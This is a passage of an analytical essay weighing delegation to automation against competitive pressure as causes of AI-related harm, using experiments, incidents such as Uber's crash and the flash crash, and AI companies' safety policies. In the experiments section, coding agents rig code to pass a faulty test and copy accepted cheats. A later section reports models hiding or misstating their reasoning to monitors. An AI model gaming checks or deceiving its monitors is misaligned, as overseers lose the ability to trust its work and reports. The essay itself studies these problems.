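| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Posts that encourage harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

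The problem grew in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou stress the relative changes, the largest being a 189% rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts. That is 3 more posts in every 100, and most of the other absolute changes are smaller. The training did work on real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 56% of 925 comparisons.

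It is less clear that competition caused the damage. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained the same amount for another purpose. A shop with no rivals also profits from persuasive advertising, so training its model on what customers like might produce just as many false claims. A supporter of the delegation account could add that the trained models disobeyed an instruction to be truthful, which makes this a control problem. A company that trained its sales agent this way without checking for lies would also be negligent.

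*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) has a cleaner comparison, because only the prompt changes. Four AI agents debated either normally or after a prompt that made the debate a contest. Without the prompt, the agents did little more than boast a bit. With it, boasting, inflammatory language and aggression all increased, most in Gemini 2.5 Pro and least in ChatGPT-4o. But rudeness in a debate is a mild harm, and a model told it is in a contest may only be role-playing.

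Competition does not always reward the worst behaviour either. Qwen3-235B and Mistral Small 4 won a tournament between AI agents in *MemeEconomy* (2026), and both behaved safely. One tournament is not enough to refute the argument that careless companies outgrow careful ones, but that argument holds only if carelessness gives companies an advantage.

### A race between people

Elias Fernández Domingos, who led the 2022 study of the collective game, and The Anh Han also ran a race experiment without AI agents. Their *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* paired participants, each playing a company. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more money immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after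 each further round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, which the two split if they were level.

A winner could still lose everything to a setback, and the risk of one grew with the share of rounds the player had played unsafely. The researchers set the maximum risk at 60% for some pairs and 90% for others, and preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90%.

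The payoffs give good reason to expect safer play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. If players are either always safe or always unsafe, being safe at 60% pays better on average only if the rival is at least 68% likely to be safe too. At 90%, a likelihood of 3% is enough. Yet players were unsafe equally often at both levels, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. A third set of pairs, with a maximum risk of 10%, behaved differently, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to a figure caption, unsafe play was less common at 10% than at the higher risks, whereas the regressions indicate that it was more common.

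The rival's previous move best predicted an unsafe choice. The odds of playing unsafe were roughly twice as high when the rival had just done so. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Among pairs who had both just played safe, the player behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with leaders more likely to play unsafe again.

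The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal. Every version of the race also included a rival, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rivalry on unsafe play from that of higher pay. The results do suggest that a danger to the racers themselves may restrain them less than Fudenberg and Koh's model implies.

### Cheating that spreads without a market

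*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) covers a setting where no companies compete and no agent gains by beating another. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it rigged its code to pass anyway.

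Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, 7% of its agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the teams' instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 44% cheated, while only 6% of agents in a team with an empty record cheated without it. Being in a team therefore made no difference until the record contained submissions to copy.

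Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped but did not stop the cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. An honest teammate's warning in the group chat was effective if it came before the system had accepted a cheat, and much less effective afterwards.

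Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the next problem.

By the working test for structural risk, no single agent made much difference. When the record showed three accepted cheats, 94% of agents running gpt-4.1 cheated, and when it showed only one, 86% still did. But the person who wrote the faulty test could have prevented all the cheating by writing a correct one. In a real company that person might be to blame, unless a careful engineer could also have missed the mistake.

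Vaid's results favour the delegation account, since the cheating spread without competition or insecurity to drive it. But an incentive was still present, because the agents could learn from the sentence about acceptance what the system would reward. The results also depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found the opposite ranking with other models, as Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so it is unclear how often such a chain would start by itself in ordinary work.

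### An experiment with four cells

None of these experiments varies both delegation and competitive incentives, and I know of none that does. The closest may be earlier studies, cited by Normann and colleagues, of markets where both people and algorithms set prices. Terrucha and colleagues varied delegation together with the number of contributions a player could choose from, rather than with competitive incentives. The effect of delegation on the size of the pot depended on that number, which is a good reason not to study delegation alone.

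An experiment based on the drug shortage could vary delegation and incentives separately. Volunteers would be divided into groups, and each would buy drugs for one hospital. Halfway through, all of them would hear the same rumour of a shortage. In half of the groups, volunteers would place every order themselves. In the other half, each volunteer would set up an agent beforehand and could not step in. Within each of these conditions, half of the groups would pay each volunteer according to their own hospital's stock. In the rest, volunteers would share equally in a fund that shrank whenever any hospital or clinic ran short.

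In the original example, the clinics went 214 doses short when every hospital doubled its order. If that is the most harm that can occur, the two accounts in their purest forms predict different patterns, and there are at least two other possibilities:

| Doses the clinics lack | People, shared pay | People, separate pay | Agents, shared pay | Agents, separate pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only incentives matter | 0 | 214 | 0 | 214 |
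| Only delegation matters | 0 | 0 | 214 | 214 |
| Each adds half | 0 | 107 | 107 | 214 |
| Harm needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 214 |

The last row shows how separate experiments can mislead. If harm needs both agents and separate pay, researchers who studied only hospitals with separate pay would find that switching from people to agents caused all 214 missing doses, while researchers who studied only agents would find that switching from shared to separate pay caused them all. Both measurements would be correct, and each would seem to explain all the harm. Researchers need all four cells to see the overlap. Separate pay adds 214 missing doses among agents and none among people, whereas in the other three rows its effect is the same for both.

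The shared fund removes rivalry between hospitals and also makes them care about the clinics, so separating those two incentives would require another group whose fund didn't depend on the clinics. Speed is harder to handle. If agents can order every second and people only every minute, the experiment tests speed as well as delegation. But making everyone order at the same pace would leave out one of the main reasons delegation might be dangerous.

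Such an experiment could also measure blame, which none of the existing ones did. Hillenbrand and colleagues could replay any algorithm against any other because their participants committed to complete sets of rules. Researchers could do the same with the purchasing agents, replacing one hospital's rules with those of a careful buyer and running the shortage again. If the clinics still ran short no matter which hospital's rules the researchers replaced, no single buyer could have prevented the harm. The same test on the groups without agents would require volunteers to write down in advance what they would do in every situation, which is already a step towards delegation.

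The experiment would also have to be large, because each group counts as only one observation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one in the 2022 study, between 67% and 87%, researchers would need about 66 groups in each of the four cells. With six people per group, that is nearly 1,600 volunteers. Testing whether incentives change the effect of delegation by a similar amount would take about twice as many.

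## Which account explains real incidents better?

Real incidents fall into four cells much like those of the proposed drug-shortage experiment, depending on whether people had handed decisions to AI or simpler automation and whether the people involved faced competitors.

| | Competitive pressure | No market rival |
|---|---|---|
| People hand decisions to automation | Uber's test car, the flash crash, German petrol stations | Dutch childcare benefits |
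| People keep the decisions | Nuclear forces that AI helps to track (hypothetical) | Neither cause present |

A list of disasters can show which account fits the facts of each case, and some cases include their own comparisons. But because the list leaves out the times when nothing went wrong, it is no guide to how often delegation or competition does harm.

### Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the official account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving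 System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. But Uber's designers had not accounted for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and the system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. A car at that speed needs at least 27 metres to stop at the hardest braking Uber allowed, and this one had about 22.

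Uber had restricted two emergency braking systems, though people often mention only one. Its own system waited a second before braking hard, to check that the danger was real and give the operator time to act. If a collision had become unavoidable by then, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe. Uber also set Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road with its brake active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

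In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of competitive pressure at Uber, engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look bad. Uber gave the NTSB more technical reasons. It said it delayed hard braking because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. It said it switched off Volvo's brake because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car had no way to choose between conflicting braking commands.

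The claim about competitors closely matches the findings of an investigation by Business Insider, which spoke to seven current and former employees and saw internal documents. In November 2017, a member of the product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard by itself. They gave safety as the reason, since a sudden manoeuvre could endanger other drivers. But insiders said managers also wanted a smooth ride for Uber's new chief executive, who they feared might close the unit.

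The timing is suspicious, but engineers who cared only about safety could have sent the same email. Business Insider says only that a wish to please the boss may have been part of the motive. A different decision is better evidence for the incentive account. In autumn 2017, Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person, and that the change let it put more cars on the road.

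After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked with Volvo to keep the factory brake on, and put a second person back in each car. The technical problem was therefore real but solvable. Uber was still trying to catch up with its competitors when it made these changes, which counts against the idea that rivalry had left it no choice. A supporter of the incentive account could reply that the death had changed Uber's incentives, because another death might have ended the project.

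The delegation account explains what happened inside the car. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. During the fatal trip, she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, while a television show streamed on her phone. The NTSB calls this a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had a camera pointing at the operator, but its managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an *Arizona State Law Journal* article, asks whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. But the delegation account cannot explain why Uber removed the second person from the car.

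This crash is a poor example of harm with no one to blame. Police called it "entirely avoidable" (Insurance Journal, 2019). County attorney Polk (2019) wrote to another prosecutor that she had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she later pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Her lawyers said that she had been looking at work messages on a second phone, and that Uber shared the blame for leaving her alone in the car.

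The working test for structural risk gives a similar answer. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down, and Volvo's simulations suggest that its brake would probably have saved her. Either Vasquez or Uber could have prevented the death, much like the two factories that poisoned the fish. A manager in Uber's self-driving unit had also raised safety concerns with executives only days before the crash, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018).

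### The flash crash

It is harder to find a culprit for the flash crash of 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the official explanation, which two US regulators published in September 2010. According to that explanation, at 2:32 pm in New York a mutual fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows a broad index of US shares. The fund was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however quickly that meant selling.

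High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second, bought many of the contracts at first but were soon mostly selling them to one another. According to the official report, quoted in the trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The fund's program treated this trading as a sign of a busy market, and its 9% rule allowed it to sell another 900 contracts for every 10,000 that the fast traders passed around.

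By 2:45 pm, offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their morning level. The E-mini had lost 5.1% in 13 minutes when the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in it for five seconds. The price then began to recover. Some individual shares and funds fared much worse, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

The delegation account fits this sequence well because what Critch and Krueger call instruction, comprehension and control all failed at once. The fund's instruction left out the price, no firm could see how the others' programs would respond, and the fall was over before most people could have understood it.

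The incentive account explains why so few traders were willing to keep buying. Holding a large stock of contracts while the price falls is risky, and nobody in this market had a duty to do it. Kirilenko and colleagues find that the combined net holdings of the fast traders and the slower market makers, who also buy and sell throughout the day, never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The fund's program sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes. Each firm sensibly limited its own risk, but together they could not absorb the sale.

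Fast traders also earn money by acting before others. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last few contracts available at each price. On a calm day, this makes the price move slightly sooner than it otherwise would, but when most people are selling, it speeds up the fall.

Both accounts have trouble explaining why the crash happened on that day. Kirilenko and colleagues compared 6 May with the three days before it and found that the link between the fast traders' purchases and price changes stayed the same during the crash. The same firms had been running similar programs for the same profits all week. The main differences on 6 May were a nervous market and an unusually large sale. Delegation and incentives may have made the market fragile, but neither explains the shock that set off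 the crash.

Economists can also explain such a crash without algorithms. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a model by Huang and Wang in which it costs traders money to stay in the market all day, so they keep too little capacity to absorb a sudden rush of sales. The price must then fall until they are willing to buy more. This favours the incentive account, although human traders would probably have taken longer than 13 minutes to produce the same fall.

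Soon after the official report came out, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the regulators, wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected to the focus on the mutual fund. It said the fund had a genuine need to protect itself and that the fund's orders made up only 1.3% of the day's trading in the contract.

In 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader. Sarao had been "spoofing", or placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of these contracts, sets out what Sarao admitted. On the day of the crash, his fake orders made up between 20% and 29% of all offers to sell E-minis.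 A program changed them more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts changed hands. A judge later sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention, citing "extraordinary cooperation" with the government, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

Sarao was guilty of manipulating the market, but that does not make him the culprit for the crash. He cancelled the main batch of fake orders at 2:40 pm, about five minutes before the lowest point. He also manipulated the price on at least 11 other days without causing a flash crash. The CFTC says that he contributed to the imbalance between buyers and sellers, not that he caused the crash alone.

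On the working test, the mutual fund may be a better candidate for blame. If it had set its program to stop selling below a certain price, the market might have had time to recover. Whether a careful fund would have set such a limit in 2010 depends on how well traders understood the danger before the crash. The flash crash may therefore be a harm with no one to blame, but only if a careful firm could have made the same mistake.

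### German petrol stations

German petrol prices allow a more precise test of both accounts. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to the competition authority, so economists can follow local competition minute by minute. Pricing software became widely available to them around 2017, and Assad, Clark and colleagues studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020).

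The economists did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. A station that began to change its prices more often and respond to rivals more quickly, for example, had probably adopted the software. They then compared the stations' margins, the difference between the price a station charges for fuel and the price it pays.

Stations that adopted the software raised their margins by about 9% on average, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where just two stations competed, margins rose by 28% when both adopted it but did not change when only one did. At a normal margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add about €1.12 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

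The delegation account can explain this pattern. The number of stations in each area did not change, and the harm appeared only when two automated systems competed with each other. If the software had simply been better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. Margins also took about a year to rise after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. Anthropic's pricing agents did something similar when they matched one another's prices to the penny.

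The same pattern counts against the simple version of the incentive account, in which more rivalry means more harm. Drivers paid more because the stations competed too little, and a price war would have helped those drivers. A broader version still fits, since the stations wanted profit and their customers bore the cost. That motive explains why the stations would welcome higher prices, but they had wanted profit before 2017 too, so it was the software that explains why prices rose.

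Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted the software from their prices, so they probably misclassified some. Stations may also have adopted it when their local market was already changing. To reduce this problem, the researchers relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted the software, since a head office is less likely to base that decision on conditions on one street. They could not inspect the programs to confirm that the software had learned to avoid price cuts.

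Blame is also harder to assign here than in the Uber case. Either of the two station owners could have kept prices down by refusing to use the software. But a careful owner has no duty to use an inferior pricing tool for drivers' benefit, so the working test doesn't require refusal. If the owners didn't agree to raise prices and neither knew the programs would have this effect, neither is obviously to blame. A software company that knew how its product affected local competition would be easier to blame.

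### Dutch childcare benefits

A government office with no competitors can do far more damage than two petrol stations. For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to pay back their childcare benefits. Parents who missed a signature or didn't pay a small part of the fees themselves could lose the whole year's benefit, and many ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

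From 2013, the authority used a self-learning model to score applications by their risk of being wrong. Amnesty International describes it in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Not having Dutch nationality was one factor that could raise a score. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the system did not show why a score was high.

Supporters of the delegation account can point to that missing explanation. The reviewer was formally in charge but could not understand the model's output, and so had little basis for disagreeing with it. The authority also had no competitors, since nobody else could pay these benefits. If only competition produced harms with no one to blame, this scandal should not have happened.

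But the delegation account explains only part of what happened. People, not the model, decided that a parent who had made a small mistake must repay everything. The tax authority read the law this way, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019. Human investigators also stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents, about 300 in one well-known case, because they suspected the agency that arranged the parents' childcare. If clerks had replaced the model, different parents would have come under suspicion, but the tax authority would have treated them the same way.

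Defenders of the incentive account can still point to other pressures. In 2013, Dutch television reported that criminal gangs had brought Bulgarians into the country to claim benefits, and politicians from many parties demanded a tougher approach. Amnesty also reports that the authority had to show that its work against fraud paid for itself. An office under that rule has a reason to recover as much money as possible, even from people who have done nothing wrong.

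The revenue target is a plausible incentive, and a researcher could test its effect. If it mattered, officials should have demanded more money from similar parents after the target took effect, or demanded less when their superiors relaxed it. Political pressure is harder to test. Politicians compete for votes over nearly everything a democratic government does, so if any wish to look tough counts as competitive pressure, no government scandal could count against the incentive account.

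Timing is a problem for both accounts. Officials were already applying the all-or-nothing reading of the law before 2013, when the model was introduced and the Bulgarian gangs caused an outcry. Part of the scandal therefore belongs in the cell of the table where neither cause is present, because a harsh rule and courts that are slow to question it can ruin people without AI or competition.

Some of the people involved were probably also to blame. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 criticised ministers, officials, members of parliament and judges. In 2017, one of the authority's lawyers had written a memo warning that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it. So many people were involved that it was hard to say who caused the whole disaster, but at least some of them knew enough to have reduced it.

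### Nuclear forces that AI can find

No well-documented incident yet shows AI causing harm purely through competition, without people handing over any decision. The closest case is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's hypothetical AI that tracks nuclear submarines. Nuclear powers deter one another partly because each can hit back after an attack, often with missiles from hidden submarines. A country that could find those submarines might be able to destroy them before they fired.

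Suppose a government expects to lose 100 units of whatever it values if its rival strikes first, and nothing if neither side strikes. If it puts the probability of an attack at *p*, its expected loss from waiting is 100*p*. While the rival's submarines stay hidden, the government would also lose about 100 by striking first, because the rival could retaliate in full. Striking would make sense only if an attack were certain.

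Now suppose AI can find most of the submarines, and a first strike would reduce the loss to 40. Striking looks better than waiting once *p* exceeds 40%. If tracking improves further and the loss falls to 20, the threshold falls to 20%. The rival can do the same calculation, so each government has to worry that the other is worried, which raises its own estimate of *p*.

In this story, the AI does exactly what its owners want. They understand the maps it produces and can turn it off, and people make every decision about war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that the fighting need not involve any AI. On a strict reading, the delegation account does not apply, because nobody has lost understanding or control of the system. The incentive account easily explains the danger, as Jervis explained the rush to mobilise in 1914.

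The governments have delegated the search for submarines, as a supporter of the delegation account could point out, but the danger does not come from the search failing. If anything, the danger grows as the system gets better. Delegation would matter more if the AI reported submarines in the wrong place and a government attacked because it trusted the report.

The example is weak evidence because it has not happened. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves say that its plausibility remains to be seen. Submarines may stay hard to find, or navies may learn to deceive the systems that look for them. Even if the technology worked, a government might refuse to start a nuclear war based on a calculation like this one, since its estimates of both *p* and the losses would be little better than guesses.

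### Scope, precision and the risk of being wrong

Either account can cover all five cases if its terms are defined broadly enough. "Incentive" can mean any reason for doing anything, which covers the Dutch politicians and the petrol stations. Critch and Krueger's broad definition of "delegation" covers the submarine search, and by the same logic it would cover using a spreadsheet or a railway timetable. Definitions this broad reduce the incentive account to the claim that people had reasons for what they did, and the delegation account to the claim that they used tools.

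Narrower definitions make the comparison more useful. Delegation should count as a cause only if people under the same pressures would have done less harm by doing the work themselves, fully aware of what they were doing. Competition should count as a cause only if easing it would have reduced the harm, even with the same technology used in the same way.

| Case | Delegation, narrowly defined | Incentives, narrowly defined |
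|---|---|---|
| Uber's test car | Explains the inattentive operator | Probably explain the loss of the second operator |
| Flash crash | Explains the speed and the feedback from the 9% rule | Explain why so few firms kept buying |
| German petrol | Explains why margins rose only when both stations adopted the software | Predict the wrong direction if rivalry is the cause |
| Dutch benefits | Explains some of the wrongful suspicion, but not the harsh repayments | Explain little, unless the revenue target proves important |
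| Nuclear tracking | Explains nothing | Explain the whole danger, if it is real |

The delegation account has somewhat broader scope, since it explains at least part of each of the four real incidents, while the incentive account clearly helps explain two. But this lead depends largely on the choice of cases, because every real incident on the list involved automation. A list of arms races and price wars would favour the incentive account.

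The petrol stations provide the best evidence on how precise each account's predictions are. An account based on interacting systems implies that one program alone should do little harm and that two should do more, as Assad and colleagues found. But it does not predict whether prices will rise or fall. The incentive account can be more exact in theory, as in the 40% threshold for a first strike, but nobody knows the real numbers to put into the formula.

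The simple incentive account is easier to prove wrong than the delegation account. It predicts that more rivalry brings more harm, and the German evidence contradicts this. Its supporters can fall back on the reasonable claim that the harm depends on who bears the costs, but they then have to specify in advance which kinds of competition are dangerous.

The Dutch tax authority's files could also provide evidence against the delegation account. Some parents came under suspicion because of the model's scores, and others because human investigators suspected their childcare agency. If officials wrongly accused the same share of parents in both groups and treated them equally harshly, then using a model to select parents for investigation made little difference.

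## Do competitive incentives explain how AI companies handle safety?

The incentive account's boldest claim is that rivalry leads the companies building the most capable AI models to take fewer precautions, even when they fear their own technology. This is true only if they would take fewer risks with less competition. Showing that they compete and also take risks does not establish this, and nobody can observe how they would have acted in 2026 without rivals.

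### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety rules take into account what their rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI added such a provision to its Preparedness Framework, which describes how it will handle dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

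Anthropic put a similar clause in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and removed its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on.

The five-team race follows the same logic, since one team's restraint made little difference. But what is reasonable for each company can be bad for the group. Suppose three companies' safeguards each score 8 out of 10. If one company drops to 4 and the other two only have to stay ahead of it, both can drop to 5, and the average falls from 8 to 4.7. Each of those two could truthfully say that it was still more careful than the first company and that its own change had added little to the danger.

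The clauses permitting weaker safeguards are good evidence that the companies expected competition to affect their precautions. They don't show that it has, because a clause changes nothing until a company uses it. If safeguards fell soon after a rival's careless release and otherwise stayed the same, that would be stronger evidence that competition affects them.

Axios describes a report card that allows a rough comparison between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI earned A's and B's for sharing information, assessing risks and holding themselves accountable. These two and Google DeepMind were far ahead of xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. All seven face strong competition, so competition alone cannot explain the gap. Being behind in the race might explain it, since weak teams in the race model cut safety. But leaders in the model also cut safety when a rival is close behind, and the three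 leading companies are close to one another. Those three may also have more money to spend on safety research.

### What insiders say

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described the mood to Mills. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release their strongest models safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

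That fear is the part of the story most relevant to the incentive account, but it is a prediction about what executives will do. Much of what Mills's sources describe is a loss of control. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to pass. The most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. A company with no rivals would face the same problem, though it might take longer to build models that cause it.

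People who have spoken publicly point more directly to competition. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reported that another researcher, Marks, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Marks added that more senior employees worry more.

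Employees who resign in public or talk to journalists have seen the companies up close, but they are not representative of the staff, because someone who thinks the company is careful has little reason to do either. Employees can also see that a manager overruled a safety concern more easily than they can see why. And fear of less responsible competitors is a convenient explanation, because every company can use it to blame others for its own haste.

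The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* quotes Anthropic as saying that without global coordination, companies and governments will have to make difficult safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure. Anthropic is well placed to know about this pressure, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also calling for binding regulation, and the case for regulation is stronger if competition prevents any company from slowing down alone.

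The clearest example of competition outweighing caution is the US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic over safety limits. In early 2026, after the dispute, the department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say its agreement leaves broad room for military use.

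Anthropic kept its limits in this case despite losing a customer, but competition made its refusal less effective. The incentive account correctly predicted here that restraint by one company would achieve little. The case does not support the stronger claim that rivalry makes careful companies less careful.

### Models held back and releases slowed

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its new model Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyberattack abilities. At about the same time, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the two companies had swapped their usual roles. OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival carried on, the opposite of what a simple version of the incentive account predicts.

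The delay may not have lasted long. On 1 September, about three weeks after news of the delay broke, OpenAI said that Astra had in fact reached its critical threshold for cybersecurity and that it would soon release the model broadly anyway. It planned to limit the most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. That same week, Anthropic updated its models in response to customers' complaints, including one that a model refused too many requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports both decisions. OpenAI might have waited longer without a rival, or it may simply have finished its checks.

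Companies have shown restraint in other cases. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models for safety that summer and published the results. Sharing of this kind probably puts a company at little disadvantage, since it need not delay the next release. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. That is stronger evidence of restraint, because such a delay slows the company's own research.

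An unreleased model is weaker evidence of restraint than it may seem. In August 2026, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that was noticeably better than its other models at many internal tasks and that it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it routinely trains exploratory models without intending to release them. Staff were already using Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data. An unreleased model can still help a company build its next one, so withholding it does not necessarily slow a race. By May 2026, according to The Next Web, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own software.

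Company leaders have also called for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. Companies that are willing to slow down together but not alone have a collective action problem, which fits the incentive account. However, a company can support a limit that does not yet exist without giving anything up.

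When companies did hold back, they had reasons besides conscience. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public and wanted to reassure investors and governments. The US government had also become involved in decisions about access to the most advanced models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the July break-in at Hugging Face had changed how AI companies thought about building larger models safely.

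These reasons are also incentives, and they encouraged caution even though competition had not eased. The fatal crash at Uber had the same effect. The evidence is therefore consistent with the broad claim that incentives shape safety decisions, but almost any evidence would be. The narrower claim that competition lowers precautions fits only some of the decisions.

### What 272 experts believe

Many people outside the companies who study AI risk consider competition one of its most dangerous features. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years.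 The highest level, catastrophic, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage.

The organisers defined competitive dynamics as a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks as the most severe of the 24 risks, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated that if companies and governments carried on as before, the chance of a catastrophe would be 16.6% from competition and about 14% from governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that cannot keep up with AI. Multi-agent risks, which come from AI agents interacting, were not among the five most severe, but the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with better precautions.

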